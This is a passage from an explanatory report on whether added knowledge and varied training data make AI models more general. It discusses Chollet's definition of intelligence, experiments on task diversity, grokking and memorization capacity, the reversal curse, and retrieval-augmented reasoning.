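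The other three terms rely on an idea from computer science, algorithmic complexity. The complexity H(S) of a program S is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and H(S | X) is the length still needed when X is already available. Let S be the shortest solution to the task at the required skill, R the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations, and N the system before training. Then:

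- Generalization difficulty is GD = H(S | R, N) / H(S). It is the share of the solution that remains to be found by someone who already has the untrained system and the best answer to the training cases. If those two together already solve the test, GD is close to 0.
- Priors are P = [H(S) − H(S | N)] / H(S), the share of the solution that the system contains before training starts.
- Experience E is the useful new information in the training data, added up step by step and divided by H(S). Data that repeat what the system already contains add nothing.

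Generalization difficulty (GD) and priors (P) each lie between 0 and 1, and GD cannot exceed 1 − P because the system does not need to find any part of the solution that it already has at the start. All three terms count only information relevant to the task, so a model's knowledge of Roman history does not count against it when the task is chess.

Suppose two systems learn a new card game and both end up winning 70% of their games. The first learns from the rules and a few dozen games. The second learns from so many games that almost every situation in the test is familiar. The values below are invented but fall within the ranges just given. The third row adds a system whose programmers wrote most of the strategy themselves.

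| System | Priors P | Experience E | Difficulty GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from a few games | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Learns from a vast number of games | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Starts with a programmed strategy | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

The skill factor is 0.7 in every row, so it doesn't affect the comparison. By this measure, the first system is nine times as intelligent on this task as either of the others, although all three play equally well. The last two rows match because the formula penalizes information equally whether it comes from programmers or from data.

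Nobody can calculate the real values, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. Researchers therefore have to use substitutes. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) measured how much AI agents improved at chess, Go and Hex (a board game in which players connect opposite sides) and divided the improvement by the dollar cost of learning. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached the highest level of play but gained only 57 percentage points per $1,000, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gained 298. The strongest player was thus far from the most efficient learner, which fits Chollet's distinction between skill and the efficiency of acquiring it. However, the estimates depend on what companies charge, so a cheap model can look efficient without learning more from each game.

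### Evidence and cause

If students can buy the answers to a school's exams, the school can no longer tell from their grades who understands the subject. Reading the answers may still help some students understand it, because they may work out from them how the problems are done. Whether a high grade is evidence of understanding is therefore a separate question from whether reading the answers improves understanding.

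Chollet's lookup table proves that a system can gain any amount of knowledge and skill without generalizing any further, so a rise in skill cannot by itself establish a rise in generality. The table also proves that knowledge does not always make a learner more general, but it doesn't settle whether knowledge makes a deep network more general. That depends on how deep networks learn, and on this point Chollet's 2019 argument relies on the evidence available at the time, so later evidence could change the conclusion.

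He made the point more strongly in 2024, when he told Patel that adding knowledge and patterns to a language model does not increase its intelligence "one bit". Yet in the same conversation he agreed that larger models learn new patterns from fewer examples, because they have more reusable building blocks. These help as long as the new patterns are a good match for what the model has already learned. This concession is important because it means knowledge can speed up later learning. The remaining dispute is about how unfamiliar a task can be before the benefit disappears.

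Chollet also said he would change his mind if he saw many cases of a model adapting on the spot to a task that is truly new relative to its training data. Patel offered what he thought was one such case. Google had given its Gemini 1.5 model a dictionary and a grammar of a language with fewer than 200 living speakers, and the model could then translate it, although the language was not in its pretraining data. Chollet replied that the model had presumably found a suitable template in its vast training data and reused it.

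The reply is plausible, since human languages have a lot in common. But a critic can say the same about any success, and someone who thinks more knowledge leads to general intelligence can blame any failure on missing facts. Deciding between them requires knowing what the model was trained on. An experimenter can test the two views by leaving everything that resembles the test out of the training data, then checking whether more varied data still helps.

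### Does the definition assume its conclusion?

Some critics think the argument is true by definition, because if intelligence means efficiency relative to knowledge, supplying knowledge does not raise it. The formula partly supports this objection. Knowledge about a task raises the priors (P) and tends to lower the generalization difficulty (GD), so it can raise the score only if it reduces the experience needed by more than it adds to the priors.

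Whether the same system counts as intelligent can change with the definition. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) counts a system as intelligent within a domain if its outputs reliably fit the concept they are meant to fit. A language model with frozen weights can meet this standard even though it can't learn anything, and so can a system that works mostly by memorizing. Under this definition, efficiency in acquiring skill is a separate dimension.

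*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) also separates the two, because a system can be "highly capable but inefficient, or efficient but narrow". It defines capability as adaptive reach, the average probability of success over a range of environments. The driving table with ten billion entries would have nearly perfect reach over a range containing only its own game, but very little over one containing everything a person does in a week. So the table can also fail to count as general under a definition based on performance, if someone chooses a wide enough range.

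Defining intelligence as efficiency also has critics. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that the definition does not specify what kind of learning to test. A system may do well when a teacher labels every example and badly when it has to explore without fixed answers. The paper also objects that the definition assumes a constant rate of learning. People often start slowly and then speed up, so which of two learners ranks higher may depend on the skill level they have to reach.

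Another complaint is that the definition centers on humans. This is deliberate, because Chollet thinks human intelligence is the only useful yardstick at present. ARC Prize, which runs a contest built on his puzzles, accordingly defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. The puzzles are meant to require only knowledge that young children have. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that such a benchmark could end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle.

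The best reply to the charge of circularity is that the definition gives no credit for already having the answer to a task, but leaves open what effect knowledge of other tasks will have. Suppose the card player that needed a vast number of games first trains on thousands of unrelated games and picks up a better way of learning. Using invented values again, it then comes to the new game with P at 0.15, needs only 0.4 of experience, and faces a GD of 0.45, because its shorter training leaves more to work out. Its result rises from 0.11 to 0.45 / 0.55, or 0.82. The formula allows this, so the conclusion about deep networks still has to come from evidence.

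Researchers can test whether more knowledge makes a system better at learning unfamiliar tasks without first agreeing on a definition of "intelligence". Those who prefer different definitions would still accept the same experiments as an answer.

### People also learn from vast experience

Patel also questioned the contrast with people. Children spend years on arithmetic and then more years on drills in algebra and geometry. They could not become mathematicians just by seeing the axioms of set theory, and hardly any of them could have invented addition. If a student who learns algebra this way understands it, Patel asked, why call it memorization when a model does the same problems after similar practice?

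Chollet accepted much of this. He said that most of what people learn in school is memorization, that people constantly match patterns, and that nobody can build a new procedure without a stock of old ones. But he replied that people are not limited to memory, and that this shows when no stored method fits a problem.

OpenAI Five also had far more practice than any human player. Someone who had done nothing but play Dota 2 for twenty years would have had less than a two-thousandth as much. This comparison somewhat overstates how efficiently people learn, because it leaves out the abilities and knowledge they bring to the game. People evolved to follow moving objects, and years of ordinary life taught them about plans, threats and rivals. The formula counts all of this as priors if it helps with the game, but nobody knows what value to give it.

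To avoid this problem, Chollet tests people and machines on tasks that need only what he calls core knowledge, such as counting, symmetry, and the idea that the world contains separate objects, so that both can start with similar relevant knowledge. This makes the comparison fairer on those tasks, but it cannot show how much of human efficiency in medicine or engineering comes from learning well and how much comes from already knowing a lot.

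### Might coverage be enough?

A practical person may not care how a system succeeds. Patel imagined a company that records the screen of every remote worker, trains a model on the recordings, and automates all their jobs. If the recordings covered nearly everything those workers do, the model would produce trillions of dollars' worth of work without generalizing very far.

Chollet conceded that memorization could automate almost any work that did not change, but he thinks most of life does change. Many insects manage with behavior fixed in their genes because their surroundings are predictable enough, and he believes humans evolved general intelligence because their own surroundings were too unpredictable for that. He compared intelligence to finding a route across a video game map where fog hides some areas and others have changed since the player last saw them. A player with a complete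 map that never changed could memorize the best route between every two points and would never have to work one out.

How much this matters depends on how fast a job changes and who deals with the changes. Training can't cover every possible situation in a task with many inputs, but a worker meets only a small part of them, and a system needs to cover only that part. Suppose that 5% of an office's cases each year are of a new kind and that the developer retrains the model every January. The model could then do 95% of the work without generalizing beyond its training. But people, or some other system, would still have to solve the other 5% without earlier examples, because their solutions become the next round of training data.

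That may be a minor limitation for many jobs, and Patel's objection succeeds for those. A system could have enormous economic effects without meeting Chollet's standard, and a government worried about unemployment would gain little from knowing that the system was skilled but not generally intelligent. The objection is much weaker for work that is mainly the other 5%, such as studying a new disease, because no recording of the answer exists until someone finds it.

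Patel also argued that training on more tasks might push a network toward more general programs, even if its developers wanted only coverage. A network has a limited number of weights, and a single program that performs many skills takes up less room than a separate program for each. Chollet agreed that networks have limited room and that a compressed solution generalizes better than a list of memorized cases. The driving table does not become more general as cases are added, because each new case takes up another cell and leaves the existing ones unchanged.

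## Can more varied training data change how a network generalizes?

Patel suggested that training on more tasks might push a network toward more general programs. Researchers can test this on small networks by generating all the data themselves. They vary the data while keeping the learning method and network structure fixed, then test the network on tasks they know the data did not include. The results are the strongest evidence against the view that more data only makes a network better at what it already does.

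### From recall to a general method

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used linear regression, the problem of predicting a number y from a list of inputs x. Each task in their main experiments has eight hidden coefficients, w. A program multiplies each input by its coefficient, adds up the results and then adds some random noise:

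y = w·x + noise

The network receives up to 16 examples of x and y from one task in its context and must predict y for the next x. It can identify the task only from these examples. The team trained transformers, the attention-based networks behind most language models, on a fixed set of M tasks, then tested them on tasks with newly drawn coefficients.

A network could do this by recall or by calculation, and the best possible version of each has a known formula. The recall predictor, whose technical name is dMMSE, assumes that the task must be one of the M training tasks. It checks how well each of these fits the examples and averages their coefficients, with more weight on the tasks that fit better:

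ŵ = Σ pᵢ wᵢ, where pᵢ = exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²) / Σₗ exp(−Eₗ / 2σ²)

Here wᵢ stands for the coefficients of training task i, Eᵢ is the sum of its squared errors on the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise. No predictor does better on the training tasks.

Ridge regression takes no account of the training tasks and calculates the coefficients from the examples:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The matrix X holds the example inputs, one per row, y holds the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. This is the usual formula for fitting a straight line, except that the term σ²I pulls the estimate slightly toward zero so that noise in a few examples affects it less. No predictor does better on average over all the tasks that the researchers' program could generate.

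Suppose each task has one coefficient, so that it is just a line through the origin, and the training tasks had slopes of 1 and 3. A new task has a slope of 2.2. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every example be x = 1, y = 2.2, and let σ² be 0.25, as in the main experiments. The estimated slopes are:

| Examples in the context | Recall predictor | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 1.76 |
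| 4 | 3.00 | 2.07 |
| 16 | 3.00 | 2.17 |

When the true slope is 2.2, more examples make the recall predictor more certain of a wrong answer, 3, because that is the closest slope it has. Ridge regression gets closer to 2.2 as examples are added.

In the main comparison, every network trained on 128 million sequences, and only the number of tasks varied. Networks trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the recall predictor, performing extremely well on the training tasks but poorly on new ones. Networks trained on more tasks did better on new tasks, and at 32,768 training tasks they matched ridge regression.

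The team then doubled and quadrupled the number of sequences without adding tasks. With up to 16,384 tasks, the extra practice made the network more specialized in those tasks, as one would expect. With 32,768 tasks or more, it moved the network closer to ridge regression. The task-diversity threshold, above which more data of the same kind strengthens the general method rather than recall, therefore lies between these two numbers.

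The networks above the threshold did worse on their training tasks than the recall predictor would have. Training rewarded only those tasks, yet it produced a method that worked on others. When Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller network four times as long, its threshold did not change, which suggests that the cause was not too little time to memorize so many tasks.

When the number of coefficients rose from eight to 32, the networks' threshold rose only from about 16,000 to 65,000 tasks. A lookup table with just two values per coefficient would grow from 256 cells to about 4.3 billion.

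Later work has mostly confirmed the effect. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found it very robust across several kinds of problem, including drawing balls from urns. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) still found a sharp transition when the training tasks had more structure, regardless of the test tasks. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) found that with more than about 256 training tasks, the network could memorize only some of them, and extrapolated that it would memorize none beyond about 5,000.

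### How far the method reaches

A new set of coefficients gives the network a new task, but the task is still linear. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, tested transformers on functions outside the families in their training data. They trained one transformer on both straight lines and sine waves. Given examples of either in its context, it recognized the type of function and continued it almost as well as if it had trained only on that type.

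The researchers then added a line and a wave together, which gives a wave that climbs or falls. The network had good methods for lines and waves separately, but none for their sum. Its predictions were reasonable when one part dominated, but when both mattered, they became erratic and the examples did not justify them.

The model also had trouble with unusual examples of a type it had trained on. The training waves had an average frequency of 1, and frequencies below 0.01 or above 5 appeared only about 100 times in a billion examples. Predictions stayed good for moderately rare frequencies but broke down at the extremes. Yadlowsky and colleagues concluded that in-context learning may depend more on what the training data cover than on any general ability to extrapolate.

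This does not contradict the regression result, because Raventós and colleagues drew the test tasks from the same range as the training tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) examined an intermediate case, in which all tasks are linear but training covers only some of the possible coefficient directions. If the tasks were points on a globe, the training tasks would fill a cap around the North Pole and the test tasks would lie near the South Pole. The networks failed on the test tasks until the cap reached about 30 degrees south, covering three-quarters of the globe, and succeeded after that. The same angle was enough in higher dimensions.

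*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) supports this mathematically. It proves that, for a simplified transformer, training on varied tasks can reduce error to almost zero on a task that the training distribution would never produce. Varied data can therefore let a network apply a method to parts of a task family it has never encountered. The line-and-wave experiment shows, however, that the method may not extend to a new family, even one made from two familiar ones.

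### Which properties of data matter

Language models develop in-context learning even though nobody designs their pretraining text as a series of regression problems. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for properties of ordinary data that could explain this. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from various alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Each training sequence contained eight drawings with number labels, followed by one for the network to label. A character normally kept the same label throughout training, so a network could succeed by memorizing the labels in its weights.

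To test in-context learning, the team gave the network four examples each of two characters that were absent from training. One character was randomly labeled 0 and the other 1, and the network had to label another drawing of one of them. It could work out the label only from the examples, and guessing would be right half the time.

Networks did better on this test when characters came in clusters during training, so that the one in question had often appeared earlier in the same sequence. Words cluster in ordinary text too. The name "Kasparov" is rare in English, but an article that contains it once will probably contain it again. Having many rare characters also helped, but neither property was enough on its own. Performance rose as the number of training characters increased from 100 to 1,600, and rose again at 12,800, which the team reached by rotating and flipping the drawings.

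Networks also relied more on the context when a character could have different labels in different sequences, as a word can have several meanings, and when the drawings of each character varied more. Both changes made labels harder to memorize, and the networks learned a method that needed less memorizing.

At first this came at a price, because the networks that learned well from context remembered few labels. Large language models can do both, and Chan and colleagues found that a skewed distribution made this possible. In a Zipf distribution, the frequency of an item depends on its rank:

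frequency ∝ 1 / rank^α

When α is 1, the most common item appears twice as often as the second and a hundred times as often as the hundredth. At about this value, the network memorized the common characters and still learned new ones from context. Natural languages also have an α of about 1, which may partly explain why text has been such good training material.

Varied training data helps only if the network's architecture can make use of it. The team gave the same sequences to recurrent networks, an older design that reads items one at a time and keeps a running summary. These networks had as many layers and weights as the transformer, but they never did better than chance on new characters.

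### Generalization that arrives late

A network can also find a general method long after it has memorized its training examples, an effect called grokking. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) studied this effect with an invented world of 2,000 entities and 20 facts about each. Two facts such as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" imply a third, that Barack's wife was born in 1964. The network was trained on all the single facts and some of the inferred ones, then tested on other inferred facts, which it had to produce without writing out the step in between.

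After about 14,000 training steps, the network got more than 99% of its training examples right but had never got more than 9.2% of the test questions right. After about 50 times as many steps on the same data, it was almost perfect on the test. Anyone who had stopped training at 14,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorize.

Inferred facts are examples of how single facts combine, and this change came faster when the training data had more of them per single fact. With 18 inferred facts for every single fact, the network scored 96.7% on the test before it had finished memorizing the training examples. Adding more facts of both kinds at a fixed ratio did not change the pattern of generalization.

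Wang and colleagues explain this by counting the facts each method has to store. Recall needs all N single facts and all φN inferred facts, where φ is the ratio of inferred to single facts. The general method looks up one fact in the network's lower layers and the next in its upper layers, so it needs at most two copies of each single fact, or 2N. When φ is 7.2, recall needs 8.2N. Training also included weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights slightly and so favors solutions that need less storage. Stronger weight decay made the change come sooner, as this explanation predicts.

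The general method failed on the 5% of single facts that the training data never used in an inferred fact. The network could recall these facts but never learned to chain them, even after two million steps. Chaining requires a copy of the second fact in the upper layers, and training had not put one there. On a comparison task, such as deciding which of two people is older, the network succeeded even with people it had never compared in training, because it looks up both ages at once in the same layers. Letting layers share weights improved the chaining, but this changes the architecture rather than the data.

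The researchers also devised a harder comparison puzzle and gave the relevant facts as text to GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading models at the time. The better score was 37.3%, when guessing would give 33.3%. A small network that trained long enough on the facts scored 99.3%. The two large models had the facts but could not use them reliably. Both are long out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

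### How much a network can store

If storage affects which method a network learns, it helps to know how much a network can hold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, first had to separate memorizing from generalizing. A model that correctly completes "2¹⁰⁰ =" may have stored the answer or calculated it. They count as memorized only the information about a text x that a good general model of such texts would not already provide:

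memorized bits = H(x | reference) − H(x | reference, model)

H is the length of the shortest description, as in Chollet's formula, measured here in bits. The reference is the good general model. If a sentence takes 100 bits to encode with the reference and 60 with the model being tested, the tested model has memorized 40 bits of it.

The team measured capacity with random strings, which contain no pattern to learn. Each string had 64 symbols from a set of 2,048, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Networks memorized small sets completely, but as the sets grew, the amount stored leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A network with 6.9 million weights could hold around 25 million bits, or 35,000 strings. Storing each weight with twice the precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

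The figure depends on what the network stores. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares it with an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight for made-up facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.78 bits per weight for random labels. The studies agree more closely that capacity grows in proportion to the number of weights.

Ordinary text contains patterns, so Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with web pages. A network memorized any dataset that fit within its capacity. The network's predictions on new text got worse as the dataset approached that capacity, then improved quickly once the dataset exceeded it. With a large enough dataset, the network completed passages from its training data correctly no more often than passages it had never encountered, so its correct completions came from generalization.

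Real language models are far beyond this point. Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, roughly a two-thousandth of that amount. Text can be compressed considerably, but nowhere near 2,000-fold.

### The compression argument

These results suggest a reason to expect generality from more data. A network can store only a limited amount, and its training data can exceed that limit. Training still rewards better predictions on all the data, so once the network cannot store every example, it can improve only by finding regularities that many examples share. Those regularities also apply to examples outside the data. Morris and colleagues offer this as one theory of why their networks began to generalize when they did.

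Raventós and colleagues found some support for it. Their smaller network, which had less room for recall, switched to the general method when trained on only 2,000 to 4,000 tasks. Weight decay also lowered this threshold, but it made the networks' predictions less accurate.

However, a network can generalize without running out of storage. Wang and colleagues' network had more than 50 million weights by a rough count, while its training answers needed only about 3.5 million bits. Even at 0.78 bits per weight, it had room for all of them, and it did memorize them before it learned the general method. A bias toward economical solutions seems to be enough to produce generalization if training continues long enough.

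Running out of storage does not guarantee that a network will discover a general rule. A network trained on more random strings than it can store fails to learn the rest, because there is no rule to discover. Discovery requires data that contain regularities and a training method that can find them.

The argument's main weakness is that compression favors any rule that fits the data, including a narrow one. Marcus trained his networks only on even binary numbers. "Copy every digit but the last, then write 0" fits these numbers as well as "copy every digit" does, and it is about as short. Adding a few odd numbers to the training data would rule out the narrow rule, which adding more even numbers could not do.

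More varied data can therefore change how a network generalizes even when more data of the same kind would not. Extra examples that fit a narrow rule leave it in place, but examples that contradict it can eliminate it. If enough narrow rules fail, a general one may become the easiest remaining rule to learn. But even varied data leaves a narrow rule in place if no example contradicts it. For example, a network trained on a mixture of separate lines and waves isn't penalized for assuming that every function is one or the other.

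### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

If a network can switch methods, larger models might suddenly gain abilities that smaller ones lack. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of apparent cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion weights, then improved sharply. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, but Google's much larger PaLM later did better than chance without a major change to either.

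In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a model is solving a sum with a four-digit answer, and its chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50% to 90%. If the digits are independent and only a completely correct answer counts, its score rises from 6% to 66%. Giving credit for each correct digit would show the gradual improvement.

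Scoring explains some reported jumps but not all, as a recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also concludes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found turning points even with continuous scores, once a model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that networks differing only in their random starting weights fell into separate groups of successes and failures, again with a continuous score. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found sharp gains when a model learned the attention patterns that a task needed.

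The dispute has limited bearing on generality, because a network can acquire a narrow skill suddenly or move gradually from recall to a general method, as the regression networks did when the number of tasks increased. Wei and colleagues compared models mainly by computation and size, and many of their model families were trained on the same number of examples at every size. Their cases therefore cannot isolate the effect of more data, let alone more varied data.

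### Does variety count as knowledge?

Under this report's definition, the regression result is a case of more knowledge changing how a network generalizes, because the developer adds data and keeps the learning method the same. The result refutes the strong claim that more data can never make a deep network more general. It also weakens the third premise of Chollet's 2019 argument, that adding data doesn't change a deep network's ability to generalize.

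A defender of Chollet could reply that the network did not benefit from the facts themselves. Ridge regression does not use the coefficients of the 32,768 training tasks, and the network would presumably have learned the same method from other coefficients drawn in the same way. A fact about the dose of ampicillin is different, because substituting another dose changes the answer. The training tasks served as practice, from which the network learned a procedure. Lenat and Feigenbaum would have called that procedure knowledge as well.

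It helps to specify what the new data adds. The hospital could train its assistant on a thousand more treatment rules in the same format, which would mostly add facts. Or it could keep the rules it has and add a thousand cases in which they interact, such as a patient with two infections, an allergy and failing kidneys. The experiments on inferred facts suggest that the cases would help the assistant more with combinations absent from its training data, though nobody has shown that the result carries over to medicine.

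Ordinary training data combine facts and variety. A new chemistry textbook, for example, contains both unfamiliar substances and unfamiliar problems. If a model becomes more general after reading more, the additional facts may have contributed little. Researchers can't easily separate the two effects because they have no agreed way to divide ordinary text into tasks and count them. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, which prevents their threshold from being used to estimate how much variety a language model would need.

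In all these experiments, the researchers also knew in advance what kind of task the test would contain. They could produce thousands of regression problems because they had already decided that the test would be regression. By Chollet's standard, such tasks are new to the network but not to its developers. A developer who wants a system to cope with a new disease cannot sample the tasks that disease will present. She can only train the system on many other diseases and other kinds of problems, and hope that the method it learns also works for the new disease.

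## Can models use the knowledge they are given?

The small network that Wang and colleagues trained could recall some facts well but never learned to chain them. Large language models have failed in similar ways, so a model may have the fact a question calls for and still answer wrongly. How often this happens depends partly on whether the fact is in the weights, in a store that the model searches, or in the context.

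### Facts that work in only one direction

Anyone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that language models often cannot. They used GPT-4 to invent celebrities, so that the model they tested could not have read about them before. Each had a unique description, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of *A Journey Through Time*. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these facts, that is, trained the finished model further on a small set of new text. Thirty of the facts were always written with the name first and thirty with the description first, each in 30 different wordings.

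The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, answered new questions about these facts exactly right at the following rates:

| Order in the training text | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.

A model might have learned the correct name even if it answers wrongly, so the team also measured the probability it gave to that name when given the description. This probability was no higher than the probability it gave to a random name from the same set. Models with 350 million weights and models with 175 billion both failed, and a dataset more than ten times as large did not help. Adding 30 facts stated in both orders, which might have trained the model to reverse such statements, did not help either.

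The effect also appears with real facts, though it is weaker. GPT-4 could name a parent of a celebrity 79% of the time, which gave Berglund and colleagues 1,573 child-parent pairs. When they asked it to name each parent's child, it succeeded in only 33% of cases, even with ten attempts. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is less direct, because outsiders do not know what GPT-4 was trained on, and OpenAI may have trained it to withhold information about private people. However, Meta's Llama-1 models had no such training and were also much better at naming the parent.

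The likely cause is the training step. When a model trains on "A is B", the step adjusts the weights to make B more probable after A. Making A more probable after B would also be useful later, but the step responds only to the current prediction error, which doesn't include predicting A from B. The models can easily reverse the sentence about Daphne Barrington when it is in the context, so they can interpret "is" correctly.

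Later researchers reduced the problem by changing how models train. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the word order reversed but names left intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. They explain that training on trillions of words doesn't solve the problem because word frequencies follow Zipf's law, so most facts are rare, and a rare fact may appear in only one order even in the whole internet. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learns to fill in gaps using the words on both sides. GLM scored about 80% on a reversal test and Llama 0%, but a different method of fine-tuning raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

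The reversal curse is therefore a limitation of one way of learning, and a different method can mostly remove it. A developer who keeps the usual method can also remove it by supplying every fact in both orders, but each reversed statement fixes only that fact. People also have trouble recalling things backward, such as the alphabet, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as the one in their fine-tuned models.

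### Combining two facts

Large language models also have trouble with questions like the one about when Barack's wife was born, in which one fact leads to the next. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested this by fine-tuning four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models recalled the individual facts perfectly. But when they had to combine two of them without writing out the intermediate step, both their accuracy and the probabilities they gave to the right answers were at chance level. When they could write out the step, their accuracy was good.

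Writing helps because it puts the first answer into the context. Once the model has written "Michelle", it needs to recall only one more fact. Without writing, it must look up both facts in a single pass, as Wang and colleagues' network had to. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier studies which found that, in large models, the linking name often appears inside the network but the higher layers fail to use it. According to the same paper, these failures vary between subjects and settings, so they are not a fixed property of the models.

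Current reasoning models routinely write out intermediate steps, so they can avoid many failures of this kind. This helps less with reversal. A model that cannot recall Tom Cruise from the name of his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, cannot write his name as a step unless it happens to list actors and recall each one's mother.

### Learning from context compared with fine-tuning

Both failures are worse when the facts are in the weights than when they are in the context. In *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave models the same information either as fine-tuning data or in the context. They then asked questions that required reversing a statement or drawing a simple logical conclusion. The models generally made these inferences more flexibly when the information was in the context.

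To improve fine-tuning, the researchers then placed the training facts in a model's context, had it write out what followed from them, and added these conclusions to the fine-tuning data. Models trained on the expanded data generalized better. The added text contained only consequences of facts already in the training data, so a shortage of facts cannot explain the earlier failures.

This approach is limited in practice because a fact has far more consequences than anyone can write out. The hospital's developer could add "patients allergic to ampicillin need the substitute" to the rule for *Listeria*, but not a sentence for every combination of illness, age and other medicines that might make the rule relevant. The model would still have to work out the rest when a case arrived.

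### A lookup memory inside the network

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, a January 2026 paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that giving a network more room to store facts improved more than its recall. This is surprising if networks often fail to use the knowledge they have. The researchers added a memory called Engram to a transformer. As the network reads, Engram converts the last two or three tokens (words or parts of words) into an address in a very large table and fetches the vector stored there. A gate then adds more or less of that vector to the network's own calculation, depending on how well it fits the context. The network learns the table's contents during training, and a lookup takes the same time however large the table is.

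The team compared this network with one that had the same number of weights, did the same amount of computation, and trained on the same text. Engram raised the score by 3.4 points on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. It also raised the score by 5.0 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, and by 2.4 points on MATH, a set of competition problems.

DeepSeek's explanation is that an ordinary transformer can't look up the meaning of a familiar phrase. A name such as "Alexander the Great" always refers to the same person, but the network still uses several early layers to assemble that meaning from the separate words. Engram supplies the meaning at once, so the early layers can start on the actual problem, as if the network had become deeper. Attention is also needed less for neighboring words and can be used for more distant ones. With Engram, the score on a test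 that hides several items in a long text rose from 84.2% to 97.0%.

These results are evidence against a neat division between a store of facts and a separate engine that reasons with them, because improving the store made reasoning easier. They do not show that additional knowledge improves reasoning, since both networks read the same text. The networks differed in architecture, which changed how easily they could access what they had learned.

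### When retrieval helps with reasoning

Studies of whether retrieval improves reasoning seem to conflict. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) found little benefit in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*. They studied a design called the nearest-neighbor language model, which keeps a large store of text and records the network's internal state at each word. When the model has to predict a word, it finds the stored states most similar to its current one and lets each vote for the word that followed it. The final prediction mixes these votes with the model's own:

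p(word) = λ · p_store(word) + (1 − λ) · p_model(word)

Here λ sets the weight given to the votes. The method worked well on tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, where patterns in the input are enough. It did poorly on questions that require several pieces of information, and it often gave wrong answers even when the researchers made sure it retrieved the right material.

The formula suggests why. Suppose the model has to complete "The inventor of dynamite was born in", and the store contains the sentences "Alfred Nobel invented dynamite", "Nobel was born in Sweden" and "The inventor of the telephone was born in Scotland." Only the last closely resembles the prompt, so it makes the model more likely to answer "Scotland". The store only supplies words that followed similar text, and no step of the method combines the two sentences about Nobel.

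In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) used ordinary retrieval, which places whole passages in the model's context. They built a broad store of web pages, textbooks, academic papers and mathematical texts, and tested models with 8 to 70 billion weights. Accuracy rose by 10% on MMLU, 33% on its harder successor MMLU Pro, 14% on the graduate science questions of GPQA and 19% on MATH. These gains are relative, so a 33% gain would raise a score from 30% to about 40%. No single type of source produced the full benefit.

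The two methods put the knowledge in different places. A model that has both sentences about Nobel in its context can read them, combine them and write out the steps, while a nearest-neighbor model receives only votes for the next word. The methods also used different stores and were evaluated on different tests. Many exam questions become much easier with one missing fact or formula, and a textbook may contain a worked solution to a similar problem. Retrieval can therefore raise scores on reasoning tests by reducing the reasoning a question requires, without making the model better at reasoning.

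### A test in which the context holds everything

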